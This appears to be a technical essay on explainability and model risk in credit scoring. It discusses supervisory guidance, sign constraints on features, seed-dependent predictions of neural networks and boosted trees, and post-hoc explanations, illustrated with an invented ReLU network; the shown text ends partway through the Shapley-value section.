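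| Text | Status | Plausible or intuitive effects | Explainability by name | Complexity and performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRA, SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024, amended April 2026 | Assumptions must be valid in their business context | Yes, as a factor in grading models | More complexity means a higher risk grade |
| ECB guide | July 2025, revised June 2026, not binding | Yes, based on binding law | Yes | Bank must weigh complexity against performance and other benefits |
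| EBA report | August 2023, not binding | The same law applies to the models it covers | Yes | Banks should avoid unnecessary complexity |
| OSFI, E-23 | Final, takes effect May 2027 | No explicit request | Yes, throughout | No explicit request |

### Do the rules already exclude deep networks?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues work at or with the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, and *Managing explanations* gives their own views. They looked at six texts on model risk, including SS1/23, the two older US texts and a draft of the Canadian guideline. Few of these mention explainability, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that the texts require it anyway, since directors are supposed to understand models well enough to challenge them, developers have to document the theory and logic, and validators have to judge conceptual soundness.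 These tasks seem very hard to do for a model that nobody can explain.

A deep network has thousands of parameters that interact in non-linear ways, and the authors conclude that nobody can "conclusively attribute" its output to combinations of its inputs. If the requirements are read strictly, a deep network may therefore be unable to comply. Poor explainability also raises a model's risk grade, and a higher grade brings stricter requirements, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest requirements for explanation.

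The point about attribution is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. In the invented network, a late payment and a nearly full card together add 0.90 to the log-odds of default. If we add the late payment first, it accounts for 0.69 and the card for 0.21. If we add the card first, it accounts for 1.04 and the late payment for −0.14. Neither split is more correct. But a small decision tree could give the same four predictions, with the same ambiguity, and the paper counts decision trees among the models people can interpret directly. A reader can look at all four cases. A network with 20 inputs has too many cases for that, and how serious this is depends on how complete an understanding the supervisor wants.

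Most supervisors do not seem to want a complete explanation of a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write only that a strict reading "may be challenging" for deep learning. The Swiss commentary *Explainability of an AI system*, on cdbf.ch, goes further and concludes that strictly applied rules "effectively prohibit" the most advanced models. The clearest support for that view comes from the United Arab Emirates, where a bank must not consider a vendor's model fit for purpose unless it fully understands it. Elsewhere, the texts have changed since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' paper. OSFI published its final guideline three days after the paper came out, and US supervisors have withdrawn both of their older texts. Their 2026 guidance allows for interpretability measures, which makes the strict reading harder to sustain.

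### Would the proposed changes let a deep network in?

Under one proposal, supervisors would set explainability standards according to the risk of each use. For critical decisions, a bank would use a model that people can interpret directly, or explain a black-box model with several methods, since one may not be enough. Developers would justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones on substantially different inputs.

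They also propose a waiver that would let a supervisor accept a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler, more traditional models. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme situations. They are more cautious about capital models, and suggest limiting complex ones to certain types of loan or setting a higher minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

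A deep network for consumer loans would have a hard time getting this waiver. The paper includes lending among the uses that should meet high standards, because customers may need an explanation of the decision. The network might well outperform a scorecard, but boosted trees usually rank borrowers better than both, so a supervisor could reasonably ask why the bank did not choose those. The bank would also have to show that the network falls only slightly short on explainability, and the paper does not say how to measure the shortfall.

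Some of the safeguards suit lending badly. One is that banks should be ready to stop using a model as soon as they find a flaw in its performance. But by the time defaults reveal a flaw, the bank may have made thousands of bad loans. It could watch for earlier signs, such as a jump in approvals or in missed first payments, but a network that misjudges one small group of borrowers might cause neither. To find that group before lending to it, the bank has to study how the network treats different borrowers, and the waiver would excuse it from part of that work.

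## Why should the effect of each feature agree with business knowledge?

US supervisors do not tell lenders whether each feature should raise or lower a score, but many lenders decide this themselves and require their models to follow it. Their main reason, which is a good one, is that loan records can make a risky borrower look safe. But business knowledge can also be wrong. A rule that late payments never lower the estimated risk is much easier to defend than a similar rule about age or the number of open accounts.

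### Writing down the signs

Before fitting the model, the lender gives each feature a sign. A plus means that the estimated risk must not fall as the feature rises, a minus means that it must not rise, and a zero sets no constraint. The lender should choose the signs first because developers who have already seen a model's curve can usually think of an explanation for it.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, set the signs of feature effects in five public datasets using a procedure that a lender could copy. The procedure combines economic reasoning with earlier credit research. The developer also checks each sign against the training data, without using the test data, and confirms that higher values in each column mean what the feature's name implies. Koklev left a feature unconstrained where the evidence was mixed. Three of eight features received a sign in data from the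 online lender Lending Club, compared with 41 of 64 in a dataset of Polish companies.

The check on the numbers can matter a lot. Suppose a lender records the months since each borrower's last late payment and enters 0 for people who have never paid late. Risk should fall as the months pass, so the lender requires the model's predicted risk never to rise as this number increases. The model must then treat people who have never paid late as at least as risky as otherwise similar people who have.

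Other codes have no obvious order. In a dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan, −2 means that the customer did not use the card, −1 that they paid in full, and 0 that they carried a balance. Higher numbers are the months of payment delay. Chen and Ye were unsure how to rank the first three codes, while Koklev assigned a single positive sign to the whole scale.

FICO released 10,459 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines for a competition on explainable models. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) reports that entrants had to make the predicted risk monotonic in some of the 23 features. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) lists a sign for each feature, with eight pluses, eight minuses and seven zeros. The table shows some of these signs, with reasons a lender might write down.

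| Feature | Sign | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts ever 60 or more days late | + | The borrower has struggled to pay before |
| Share of revolving credit in use | + | Little room is left for an emergency |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | + | The borrower may be short of money |
| Months since the last late payment | − | Old trouble matters less |
| Average age of accounts | − | A longer record is better evidence |
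| Total number of accounts | 0 | Few accounts may mean inexperience, many may mean too much debt |

People can disagree about the sign of a feature's effect even when they use the same data. *Rethinking Log Odds* treats the borrower's worst delinquency as a category and puts no monotonicity constraint on it, whereas *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) says risk should rise with its severity.

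### Comparing late payments

A model in which every kind of late payment raises the predicted risk can still give a long delay no more weight than a short one. In *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) therefore distinguish individual monotonicity, which concerns one feature, from two forms of pairwise monotonicity, which compare the effects of two features.

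Let f be the estimated risk, x a feature with a plus, and z all the other features. Individual monotonicity requires that, for every z,

f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′

An additional payment made 30–59 days late must not lower any applicant's estimated risk. The invented network from earlier sections breaks this rule, because a late payment lowers the estimated risk of people who are close to their credit card limits.

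Now let u be the number of payments 60–89 days late and v the number 30–59 days late. Weak pairwise monotonicity of u over v requires that, for every z and every c > 0,

f(u, v + c, z) ≤ f(u + c, v, z) whenever u = v

If a borrower has equal numbers of 30-day and 60-day delays, additional 60-day delays must raise the risk at least as much as the same number of additional 30-day delays.

Strong pairwise monotonicity uses the same inequality without the condition u = v, so it applies from any starting point. Payments 90 or more days late should outrank 60-day delays in this strong sense. The strong form is transitive, so if 90-day delays outrank 60-day delays and 60-day delays outrank 30-day delays, then 90-day delays outrank 30-day delays.

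Chen and Ye illustrate the difference with made-up probabilities of default from a sound model and from one that approximates it by adding up a separate effect for each kind of delay.

| Payments 60+ days late | Payments 30–59 days late | Sound model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

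Both models satisfy individual and weak pairwise monotonicity here, but the additive model breaks strong pairwise monotonicity. For a borrower who already has one long delay and is now 35 days behind on another payment, it predicts a risk of 50 percent if the borrower pays today and 40 percent if the borrower waits until day 60, so the borrower does better by waiting. If no past borrower had one delay of each kind, both models fit the lender's records equally well, and no test on those records would reveal the fault.

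Ordinary scorecards can have this fault too. Suppose a scorecard adds 0.69 to the log-odds of default for the first 30-day delay and stops counting 60-day delays after the second. A borrower with two 60-day delays and no shorter ones then has 0.69 added for a 30-day delay but nothing for another 60-day delay. More generally, Chen and Ye prove that if a model adds up a separate smooth effect for each feature, and the effect of the more serious feature levels off anywhere, strong monotonicity holds only if the less serious feature has no effect at all.

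A developer can avoid this by using one feature to count all payments at least 30 days late and another to count all those at least 60 days late. A 60-day delay then adds one to both counts, while a 30-day delay adds one only to the first. If risk never falls as either count rises, a 60-day delay always raises risk at least as much as a 30-day delay.

The strong form would be too strict for some comparisons, especially between recent and old events. A single recent credit application is a worse sign than a single old one. But Chen and Ye's earlier paper points out that it is unclear whether five recent applications are worse than two recent and three old ones, since the second pattern suggests a long-standing need for money. A lender would impose only the weak form here.

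### Loans the lender never made

The best argument for setting the sign of each feature's effect in advance is that a lender observes repayment only on the loans it made. Suppose its loan officers judge each applicant to be financially weak or strong, using interviews and documents that are not recorded in its database. The lender approves every applicant without a past bankruptcy, half of whom are weak. Of the applicants with a past bankruptcy, it approves only the strong ones.

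| | Default rate, weak applicants | Default rate, strong applicants | Default rate in the lender's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past bankruptcy | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Past bankruptcy | 15% | 4% | 4% |

Bankruptcy raises the default rate among both weak and strong applicants. In the records, however, it seems to lower the rate from 6 to 4 percent, because the applicants with a bankruptcy had passed a stricter check by loan officers. A model without data on the officers' judgement will treat bankruptcy as lowering risk, whether it is a logistic regression or a deep network.

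The 4 percent is accurate as long as the officers keep checking. But if the lender lets the model decide alone, and half of the applicants with a bankruptcy are weak, 9.5 percent of them will default, while the model still predicts 4 percent.

Requiring a plus sign on bankruptcy stops it from lowering the predicted risk but does not recover its true effect. Suppose the records contain 9,000 loans to people without a bankruptcy and 1,000 to people with one. The best fit under this constraint gives everyone the same risk, 5.8 percent, still far below 9.5 percent. The lender would do better to record the officers' judgement and include it as a feature. A logistic regression could then learn from strong applicants that bankruptcy roughly doubles the odds of default. Applying that effect to weak applicants gives a risk of about 18 percent, which is too high but much closer to the true 15 percent.

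Selection may also explain the misleading pattern in missed payments that Chen and Ye describe. In their Taiwanese card data, the default rate rises with the length of the latest delay up to three months, then falls at four. The dataset lacks the information needed to check their explanation. Long delays are also rare (only 65 of 30,000 customers were more than four months behind), so some of the fall could be due to chance. When Chen and Ye constrained the effect to be positive, the network's curve became almost flat beyond two months, which they also consider wrong.

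### Recessions, incentives and reasons

Lenders also want a model to keep working when conditions change. If house prices rise throughout the years covered by the data, borrowers in trouble can sell or refinance, so people with large debts hardly default more often than others. A flexible model may even find that debt lowers risk slightly. When prices fall, large debts become dangerous. A lender that remembered an earlier crash would have required that more debt never lower the predicted risk. This would have ruled out the wrong direction, but it would not have shown how large the effect would become.

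There is little evidence that signs help in this way. Chen and Ye expect their constrained network to do better on new data, but acknowledge that their experiments don't show this. Koklev trained models on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018. The models with signs ranked borrowers no better than the models without them. This was a mild test, because there was no recession in 2017 or 2018.

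A model that can score people higher for paying later gives borrowers an incentive to delay, however well it predicts, and some may learn to do so. Chen and Ye add that these borrowers would avoid the combinations of late payments that the model mistakenly scores too low, so the lender might never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

I doubt that many people would do this, since few applicants know the formula and paying late usually costs money.

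It is unfair to rank a borrower who pays 60 days late above one who pays 35 days late, even if neither knows how the score works. This argument applies only to what borrowers can control, such as late payments and card use, so it does not justify requiring the score to rise or fall with the average age of accounts.

Requiring each feature's effect to have the expected sign also helps with the reasons lenders must give refused applicants. In the invented network, a clean payment record counts against an applicant whose credit card is near its limit. A lender that refuses this applicant must either cite the clean record as a reason, which is absurd, or omit something that affected the score. Requiring that more late payments never lower the predicted risk prevents this, although it does not show which of the remaining reasons mattered most.

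### A sign set by law

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) calls monotonicity constraints essential to the legal requirements for lending models. US law has no such general requirement, but it does restrict the direction of the effect of one feature, the age of older applicants.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of Regulation B, allows a lender to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as elderly applicants never get a "negative factor or value" for being old. The Federal Reserve's parallel version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), defines elderly as 62 or older, and a negative value as one less favourable than the lender's experience warrants or than the value for the under-62 age group that the lender favours most.

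Suppose a scorecard gives 0 points to applicants under 30, 10 points to those aged 30–44 and 25 points to those aged 45–61. Applicants aged 62 or older must then get at least 25 points, even if 15 would fit the lender's own loan data better. If 30 fits the data best, these applicants must get 30.

This rule constrains the sign of age's effect but does not require full monotonicity. Below 62, the points can rise and fall with age in any way the data support. In a deep network, the effect of age can depend on every other feature. The official commentary is written in terms of points and scorecards, and does not explain how to apply the rule to such a network. A cautious lender would check that f(a, z) ≤ f(b, z) for every age a of 62 or more, every younger age b and every z.

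A lender cannot avoid the rule by building a separate scorecard for older people. The CFPB treats a system as scoring age if it splits applicants by age and puts the elderly in a narrow age range, but not if the scorecard that includes them covers a wide age range.

To score age, the lender must also base the system on data about creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants, use accepted statistical methods and revalidate the system periodically. Otherwise the law treats the system as judgmental, and the lender may consider age only to assess another relevant fact, such as whether an applicant's income will continue after retirement.

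### When business knowledge is wrong

Risk can rise over part of a feature's range and fall over another. Koklev doesn't constrain the direction of age's effect because its relationship with risk is often U-shaped, and requiring risk to only rise or only fall with age would flatten one side of the U.

A more common difficulty is that lenders learn from borrowers who differ in many features at once, whereas a sign describes the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. People with larger card balances may default more often, but that does not show that predicted risk should rise with the balance when the model also includes the share of the limit in use. Suppose two people each use half of their limits, and one owes $5,000 on a $10,000 limit while the other owes $1,000 on a $2,000 limit. The first person owes more, but another lender has also trusted them with more credit, so it is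 not clear who is riskier.

Koklev tested the expected signs by reversing them. In one of the three boosting programs, imposing the expected signs reduced the AUC by an average of 0.9 percent compared with a model without sign constraints, and imposing the reversed signs reduced it by 8.6 percent. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of US borrowers, reversing the signs increased the reduction from 0.2 to 21.2 percent. This is good evidence that most of the important expected signs agree with that dataset.

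The result for Polish companies is less reassuring. Requiring the expected signs reduced the AUC by 2.3 percent, and requiring the opposite signs reduced it only 1.6 times as much. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints may be too many for about 10,500 companies. Some of the expected signs may also be wrong, and Koklev recommends reconsidering them when they reduce the AUC about as much as the opposite signs do.

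In the bankruptcy example, this test would favour the wrong sign, because the lender's records support it. Any procedure that checks signs against training data has the same problem. If a developer drops every sign that the data contradict, the remaining signs offer little protection against misleading data. But if the developer keeps them all, the data cannot correct any that rest on prejudice.

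A different objection is that monotonicity can conflict with trends. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, requires the score to be monotonic in every month's raw figures, not just in the features calculated from them. Suppose one borrower used 20 percent of their card limit six months ago and uses 50 percent now, while another used 50 percent at both times. A lender might reasonably see the first as riskier because their debt is growing. Tan's rule forbids the score from ranking them that way, because the second borrower's card use was at least as high in both months.

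Tan adopts the stricter rule so that higher card use in any month can never improve a score, and refused applicants know which direction would help them. But the rule excludes features such as the slope of card use, which Tan acknowledges have predictive value and are common among lenders. A lender that puts a plus on the slope can keep that information. This seems the better choice for most lenders, since a refused applicant can change next month's balance but not the balance of six months ago.

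### A condition or a hypothesis?

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) treats monotonicity as "normative rather than statistical" and rules out any model that violates it, however well the model predicts. The other view is that the expected sign of a feature's effect is a hypothesis about borrowers, which the lender should write down, test, and drop if good evidence contradicts it.

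Tan's two papers differ on whether regulation requires the strict rule. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features* presents it as a requirement of regulated credit scoring and cites the 2011 guidance, which supervisors had already replaced. The companion paper describes it as a commitment that Tan chose, "not a regulatory mandate", which is right, since neither version of the guidance mentions monotonicity.

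The 2026 guidance fits the hypothesis view better. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the Federal Reserve writes, "quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment". A sign based on lending experience is such a judgement. The Federal Reserve also lists comparing alternative assumptions as a possible model test, so a lender could fit the model with and without the sign constraint and examine the borrowers whose scores change most.

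The normative view is still useful when a lender has no data to test the sign. The lender in the bankruptcy example has no loans to weak applicants with a past bankruptcy, so good results on its existing loans are no reason to drop the plus sign. It could get the missing evidence by approving 400 randomly chosen applicants with a past bankruptcy. If half are weak, about 38 would default, compared with 24 if all 400 had the same 6 percent risk as everybody else. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. At the earlier figures of $150 profit per repaid loan and $1,500 loss per default, lending to the 200 weak applicants would cost about $19,500.

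For late payments, the arguments about fairness and incentives would justify a plus sign even if an experiment like this found no effect. For most other features, a lender should be willing to change the sign if the evidence contradicts it. But under the age rule, a US lender may not give a 65-year-old fewer points for age than the younger group it favours most, however strong the evidence from its own loans.

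## Where does an ordinary deep network fall short?

An ordinary deep network is trained only to predict default, with no constraint on any feature's effect. Its main weakness is that some features' effects can have the opposite sign from what the lender expects, even when the network predicts as well as one that satisfies every expected sign. These violations may affect only a small group of borrowers, which makes them hard to find. Boosted trees share this weakness.

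The withdrawn 2011 guidance is still the best checklist of evidence. In it, the OCC (2011) recommends reasons for every design choice, the sensitivity analysis described earlier, and tests with extreme inputs to find where the model stops working. The Federal Reserve now adds that more complex models need more rigorous testing, so a network should come with more of this evidence than a scorecard.

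### Reasons for the design

Developers usually choose settings such as the number of layers or the length of training by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on loans held back from training. This is legitimate evidence for the choice, but the differences in performance are often too small to support much of a conclusion. Chen and Ye trained four kinds of network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, and all had an AUC between 0.795 and 0.802. One of them added up a separate unconstrained effect for each feature, so its effects were easy to plot. For borrowers with more than one late payment, it gave payments 30–59 days late more weight than payments 60–89 days late, which one could not tell from its AUC.

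Before training, the computer fills the network with small random weights that depend on a number called the seed, and nobody can explain why one seed suits a lender better than another. The weights have to differ because units that start out identical and have identical connections would change in the same way during training and remain copies of each other. But a different seed can also change whether a particular applicant gets a loan.

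### How a late payment can lower the estimated risk

Let x be an applicant's number of late payments and u the share of the card limit in use, and suppose that a network calculates

log-odds of default = −5 + x + 4u − 1.5 max(0, x + 2u − 2)

The max(0, …) is a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero. The network has three ReLUs, whose inputs are x, u and x + 2u − 2. Since x and u are never negative, the first two units output them unchanged. The last layer multiplies the three outputs by 1, 4 and −1.5 respectively, adds the results and subtracts 5.

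When x + 2u is below 2, the third unit outputs zero and the formula is −5 + x + 4u. This is an ordinary logistic regression in which each late payment adds 1 to the log-odds. When x + 2u is above 2, the third unit switches on and the formula becomes −2 − 0.5x + u. This is also a logistic regression, but each late payment now subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds.

| Share of limit in use | No late payments | One late payment | Two late payments |
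|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 26.9% | 18.2% | 11.9% |

A first late payment raises the log-odds of default by 1 for a borrower who uses 20 percent of their card limit, but lowers them by 0.5 for a borrower who uses all of it. The second borrower's probability of default drops from about 27 to 18 percent. In the middle row, the first late payment raises the risk and the second lowers it.

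The sign changes because x reaches the output by two routes. The direct route has a weight of 1. The other goes through the third unit and has a weight of −1.5, but it counts only when that unit is on. Every ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. To find a feature's weight in a region, one multiplies the weights along each route through the active units and adds the products. At the boundary of a region, a unit switches on or off, which adds or removes routes and can reverse the sign of the total. Ordinary training fits the weights to recorded defaults without constraining these totals.

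A validator could read any single region like a scorecard, but there are too many regions to read them all. The network from the first section has 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units, and its first layer alone can create more than 10¹⁶ regions. If a bank has a million past borrowers, at most a million regions contain one, so the validator could check all of those and still miss the region where the next applicant falls.

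A network can learn a reversal by chance. Suppose the lender's records contain only ten borrowers with a full card and a late payment, each with a 35 percent risk of default. There is a 26 percent chance that two or fewer default, which would make the group look safer than people with a full card and no late payments. A flexible network may fit that difference. Selective lending, as in the bankruptcy example, can produce the same pattern in a much larger sample.

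An average hides the reversal, as it did with the invented network in earlier sections. If 90 percent of applicants use 20 percent of their limit and the other 10 percent have full cards, a first late payment raises the log-odds by 1 for the first group and lowers them by 0.5 for the second. The average change is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = +0.85.

### Interactions and small changes

In this example, a validator who tests late payments separately at low and high card use will find the interaction immediately. In a real network, the reversal might appear only for people with high card use, a short credit history, a recent move and a high income. Dividing each of 20 features into high and low values creates more than a million groups, most of which contain no borrowers. The validator can search for interactions that lending experience suggests, but the OCC wanted to find the unexpected ones.

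An ordinary network does better when inputs change only slightly. The output of a ReLU network never jumps, because the formulas on either side of a boundary give the same value there. In the example, one more percentage point of card use changes the log-odds by at most 0.04. Trained networks can be much steeper, but a validator can measure the slope for every past borrower.

However, a test with very small changes can give the wrong sign. For an applicant with no late payments who uses 90 percent of their limit, x + 2u is 1.8, so the third unit is off. Going by the slope, a late payment would add 1 to the log-odds. But late payments come in whole numbers, and the first one takes x + 2u to 2.8, far beyond the boundary, so the log-odds fall by 0.2. Validators should therefore test changes that can happen to an applicant.

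### Extreme inputs

A ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond its last boundary. In the example, the estimated risk for somebody who uses 20 percent of their limit is 0.1 percent with ten late payments, compared with 1.5 percent with none. Testing the extreme inputs that the OCC recommended would expose this immediately, and the lender could then refuse to score anybody with more late payments than anyone in the training data.

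Unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to catch than a single extreme value. A 22-year-old with a high income and a large mortgage may be within the normal range on every feature and still resemble no one in the lender's records. Checking each feature against its own range will not show that the network's prediction for this applicant is unreliable.

### Two seeds, two decisions

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks on each of two credit datasets, changing only the random seed, and compared the yes-or-no predictions of 24 networks at a time. On the Taiwanese credit card data, the networks were 82 percent accurate and their accuracy varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but at least one of the 24 disagreed with the others on 8.2 percent of the test customers. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset,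 they disagreed on 57 percent. When the researchers left a single borrower out of the training data instead of changing the seed, the networks disagreed on 3.1 percent of customers in the Taiwanese data and 26.2 percent in German Credit.

These figures overstate how often a lender would reverse a decision by retraining its network. They include a customer even if 23 networks agree and one does not, and in that case two networks picked at random disagree only one time in twelve.

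The feature effects were less stable than the decisions. Black and colleagues ranked the features for each borrower by the slope of the network's output. Two networks shared an average of 3.8 of their top five features for the same Taiwanese customer, but only about 1.4 for the same German borrower. That is hardly more than the average of 1.0 for two different German borrowers in the same network. The effects of some features even had opposite signs in different networks.

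Black and colleagues also prove that two networks can make the same decision about every applicant yet have completely different slopes almost everywhere. To build the second network, they start with any bounded, continuous function that has the desired slopes. They add a constant where the first network refuses applicants, to keep the function above the cut-off, and subtract a constant where it approves them, to keep the function below. The constants don't affect the slopes, except close to the cut-off. The proof is about yes-or-no decisions, but a lender also needs accurate probabilities, and two networks that agreed on every possible applicant's probability would also have the same slopes. A lender can rule out many of the strange networks that the proof allows by checking their probabilities against actual default rates, at least where it has enough borrowers.

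More data seems to reduce how much retraining changes a model's explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained trees and networks with different seeds and compared how features ranked in importance for each borrower. Their explanation method also uses random samples, so they varied its seed separately. On the smaller German Credit dataset, retraining the model generally changed the rankings more than rerunning the explanation did. On the 45,000 borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, the reverse was true. Networks often varied more than trees, but this depended on the dataset, and Hwang and colleagues do not conclude that having more weights was the cause.

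The training method also affects how consistent a network's predictions are. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), deep networks of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions in up to about half of all cases. In one comparison, the networks were more accurate and more consistent when the developer reshuffled the data during training or used dropout, which switches off random units.

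According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, two networks trained with different seeds should disagree about as often as either is wrong. This holds if the networks' votes are calibrated, so that, for example, when 80 percent of networks predict default for a group of borrowers, 80 percent of the group defaults. A random network is then wrong for 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the group, and two random networks disagree on 32 percent of it too.

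The Taiwanese credit data do not follow this rule. The networks were wrong about 18 percent of customers, but the figures imply that two networks picked at random disagreed on at most 4 percent. The networks must often have made the same mistakes, probably because many customers who default look just like customers who repay. So if a lender trains 20 networks and all of them approve an applicant, the decision does not depend on the seed, but it may still be wrong.

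### Measuring the disagreement

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose calculating a conflict ratio for each applicant, which is the share of similarly accurate models that give the minority decision. If 18 of 24 networks would approve an applicant and six would refuse, the ratio is 0.25. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the models are evenly split.

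They recommend varying the training data as well as the seed, for example by drawing random samples of past borrowers. In their experiments with decision trees, changing only the seed and the settings missed many of the conflicting cases. But on employment data, where the best tree was right 77.6 percent of the time, they accepted trees up to ten percentage points worse. No lender would consider those equally good, and a narrower margin would probably reveal less conflict. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that disagreement may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests. It proposes measuring how much disagreement remains among models that meet further requirements, such as monotonicity.

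A lender could use the conflict ratio to decide which applications need a human reviewer. Black and colleagues do something similar by letting several networks vote and making no prediction when the vote is too close. With 20 networks per group, no two groups made opposite predictions about the same person in the test data. The groups made no prediction for 2.3 percent of the Taiwanese customers and 16.5 percent of the German borrowers. Voting does not help if all the networks learned the same wrong sign from misleading loan records.

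Validators can also apply a stricter standard to claims about a network. Tan counts a difference between two models only if it is statistically clear at every random seed tested. A developer who claims that late payments raise the estimated risk could show that this holds at every seed, both for borrowers who have reached their card limits and for those who have no card balance.

### What boosted trees have in common with networks

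Most of these problems do not come from depth. A single decision tree can reproduce the reversal in the example by testing first whether the card is near its limit, then whether there is a late payment. Each of the four end points can take any value that fits the data.

Boosted trees can also depend on the seed. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on the Taiwanese data with different seeds. The AUC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781, and the credit limit was the most important feature in 96 of the models and the second most important in the other four. Overall agreement between the rankings was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one mid-ranked feature, whether the customer had carried a balance in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79. They ranked features by importance across all customers, so the rankings for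 a single customer may well vary more.

Different training data can have a larger effect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) compares two boosted-tree models for college admissions, one trained on a single year of applicants and the other on two. They performed about equally well but put 73.2 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, although many may have moved by only one tenth. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), several models, including a random forest (which averages many decision trees), learned to predict 10,000 simulated credit scores that came from a known formula. The models were equally accurate, but the features' order of importance differed between them.

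| | Boosted trees without constraints | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a feature effect | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Features in one interaction | No more than the tests in a row in one tree | Possibly all |
| Small change in an input | No effect, or a jump at a threshold | Gradual change, sometimes steep |
| Inputs far beyond the training data | Output stays flat | Output continues in a straight line |
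| Random seed | Matters only if training uses random samples | Determines the starting weights |

Trees are worse at handling small changes. If a tree tests whether card use is above 70 percent, the estimated risk can jump when card use rises from 69.9 to 70.1 percent.

The most useful advantage of tree ensembles over ordinary deep networks is that the developer can limit interactions between features by setting a maximum tree depth. If each tree has at most two tests in a row, no interaction involves more than two features, so a model with 20 features has at most 190 interactions for the validator to check. With one test per tree, there are none. An ordinary network has no such setting because every unit in the first layer combines all the features, so the developer has to change how the network is connected to limit interactions in the same way.

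## Can explanations computed after training show that a network is sound?

A post-hoc explanation can show that a network treats some borrowers wrongly, but it cannot rule this out for borrowers nobody has tested. Most popular methods summarise the network's behaviour, which can make a feature's effect look normal even when its sign is reversed. A bank can check the sign more reliably by changing that feature for each past borrower and looking at the individual results.

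The small network from the previous section makes it easy to compare the methods, because we already know its fault. It calculates

log-odds of default = −5 + x + 4u − 1.5 max(0, x + 2u − 2)

where x is the number of late payments and u is the share of the card limit in use. For a borrower with a full card, the first late payment lowers the log-odds by 0.5, from −1 to −1.5, and a good explanation should show this.

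### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The validator sets that feature to some value v for every borrower in the data, leaves the rest of each record alone, and averages the predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, zᵢ)

Here f is the network's output, zᵢ stands for the other features of borrower i, and n is the number of borrowers. Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve.

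The curve can rise even if the effect is reversed for one borrower in ten, as the earlier examples showed. The simplest remedy is to draw a separate line for each borrower instead of averaging. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention these individual conditional expectation plots as a way to reveal interactions that the average can hide. A million lines are too many for a person to inspect, but a computer can count the ones that slope the wrong way and list the borrowers they belong to.

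Partial dependence also relies on borrowers who cannot exist. If the validator sets the age of the oldest account to 30 years for everybody, the average includes 22-year-olds with 30-year-old accounts. The training data contained no such borrowers, but the network's predictions for them count as much as any others. Accumulated local effects plots mostly avoid this problem. They measure how predictions change across each short interval of an input, using only borrowers whose own values lie in that interval, and then add up the changes. They are still averages, so they can hide a reversal too.

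Checking borrowers one by one can give strong evidence about the people a bank already serves. If the bank draws 10,000 applicants at random and finds no reversal, it can be 95 percent confident that the network reverses the effect for fewer than about three in 10,000 applicants of the same kind. That estimate no longer holds if the bank launches a product that attracts different people.

### Shapley values

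Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. In credit, they divide the difference between a borrower's prediction and the prediction for a baseline, such as somebody with no late payments and an empty card. One starts from the baseline and switches the features to the borrower's own values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

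φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i, and m is the number of features. v(S) is the output when the features in S have the borrower's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With two features, there are only two orders. The network's log-odds are −5 for the baseline, −4 with only the late payment, −1 with only the full card, and −1.5 with both.

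| Order | Late payment adds | Full card adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | +1.00 | +2.50 |
| Full card first | −0.50 | +4.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.25 | +3.25 |

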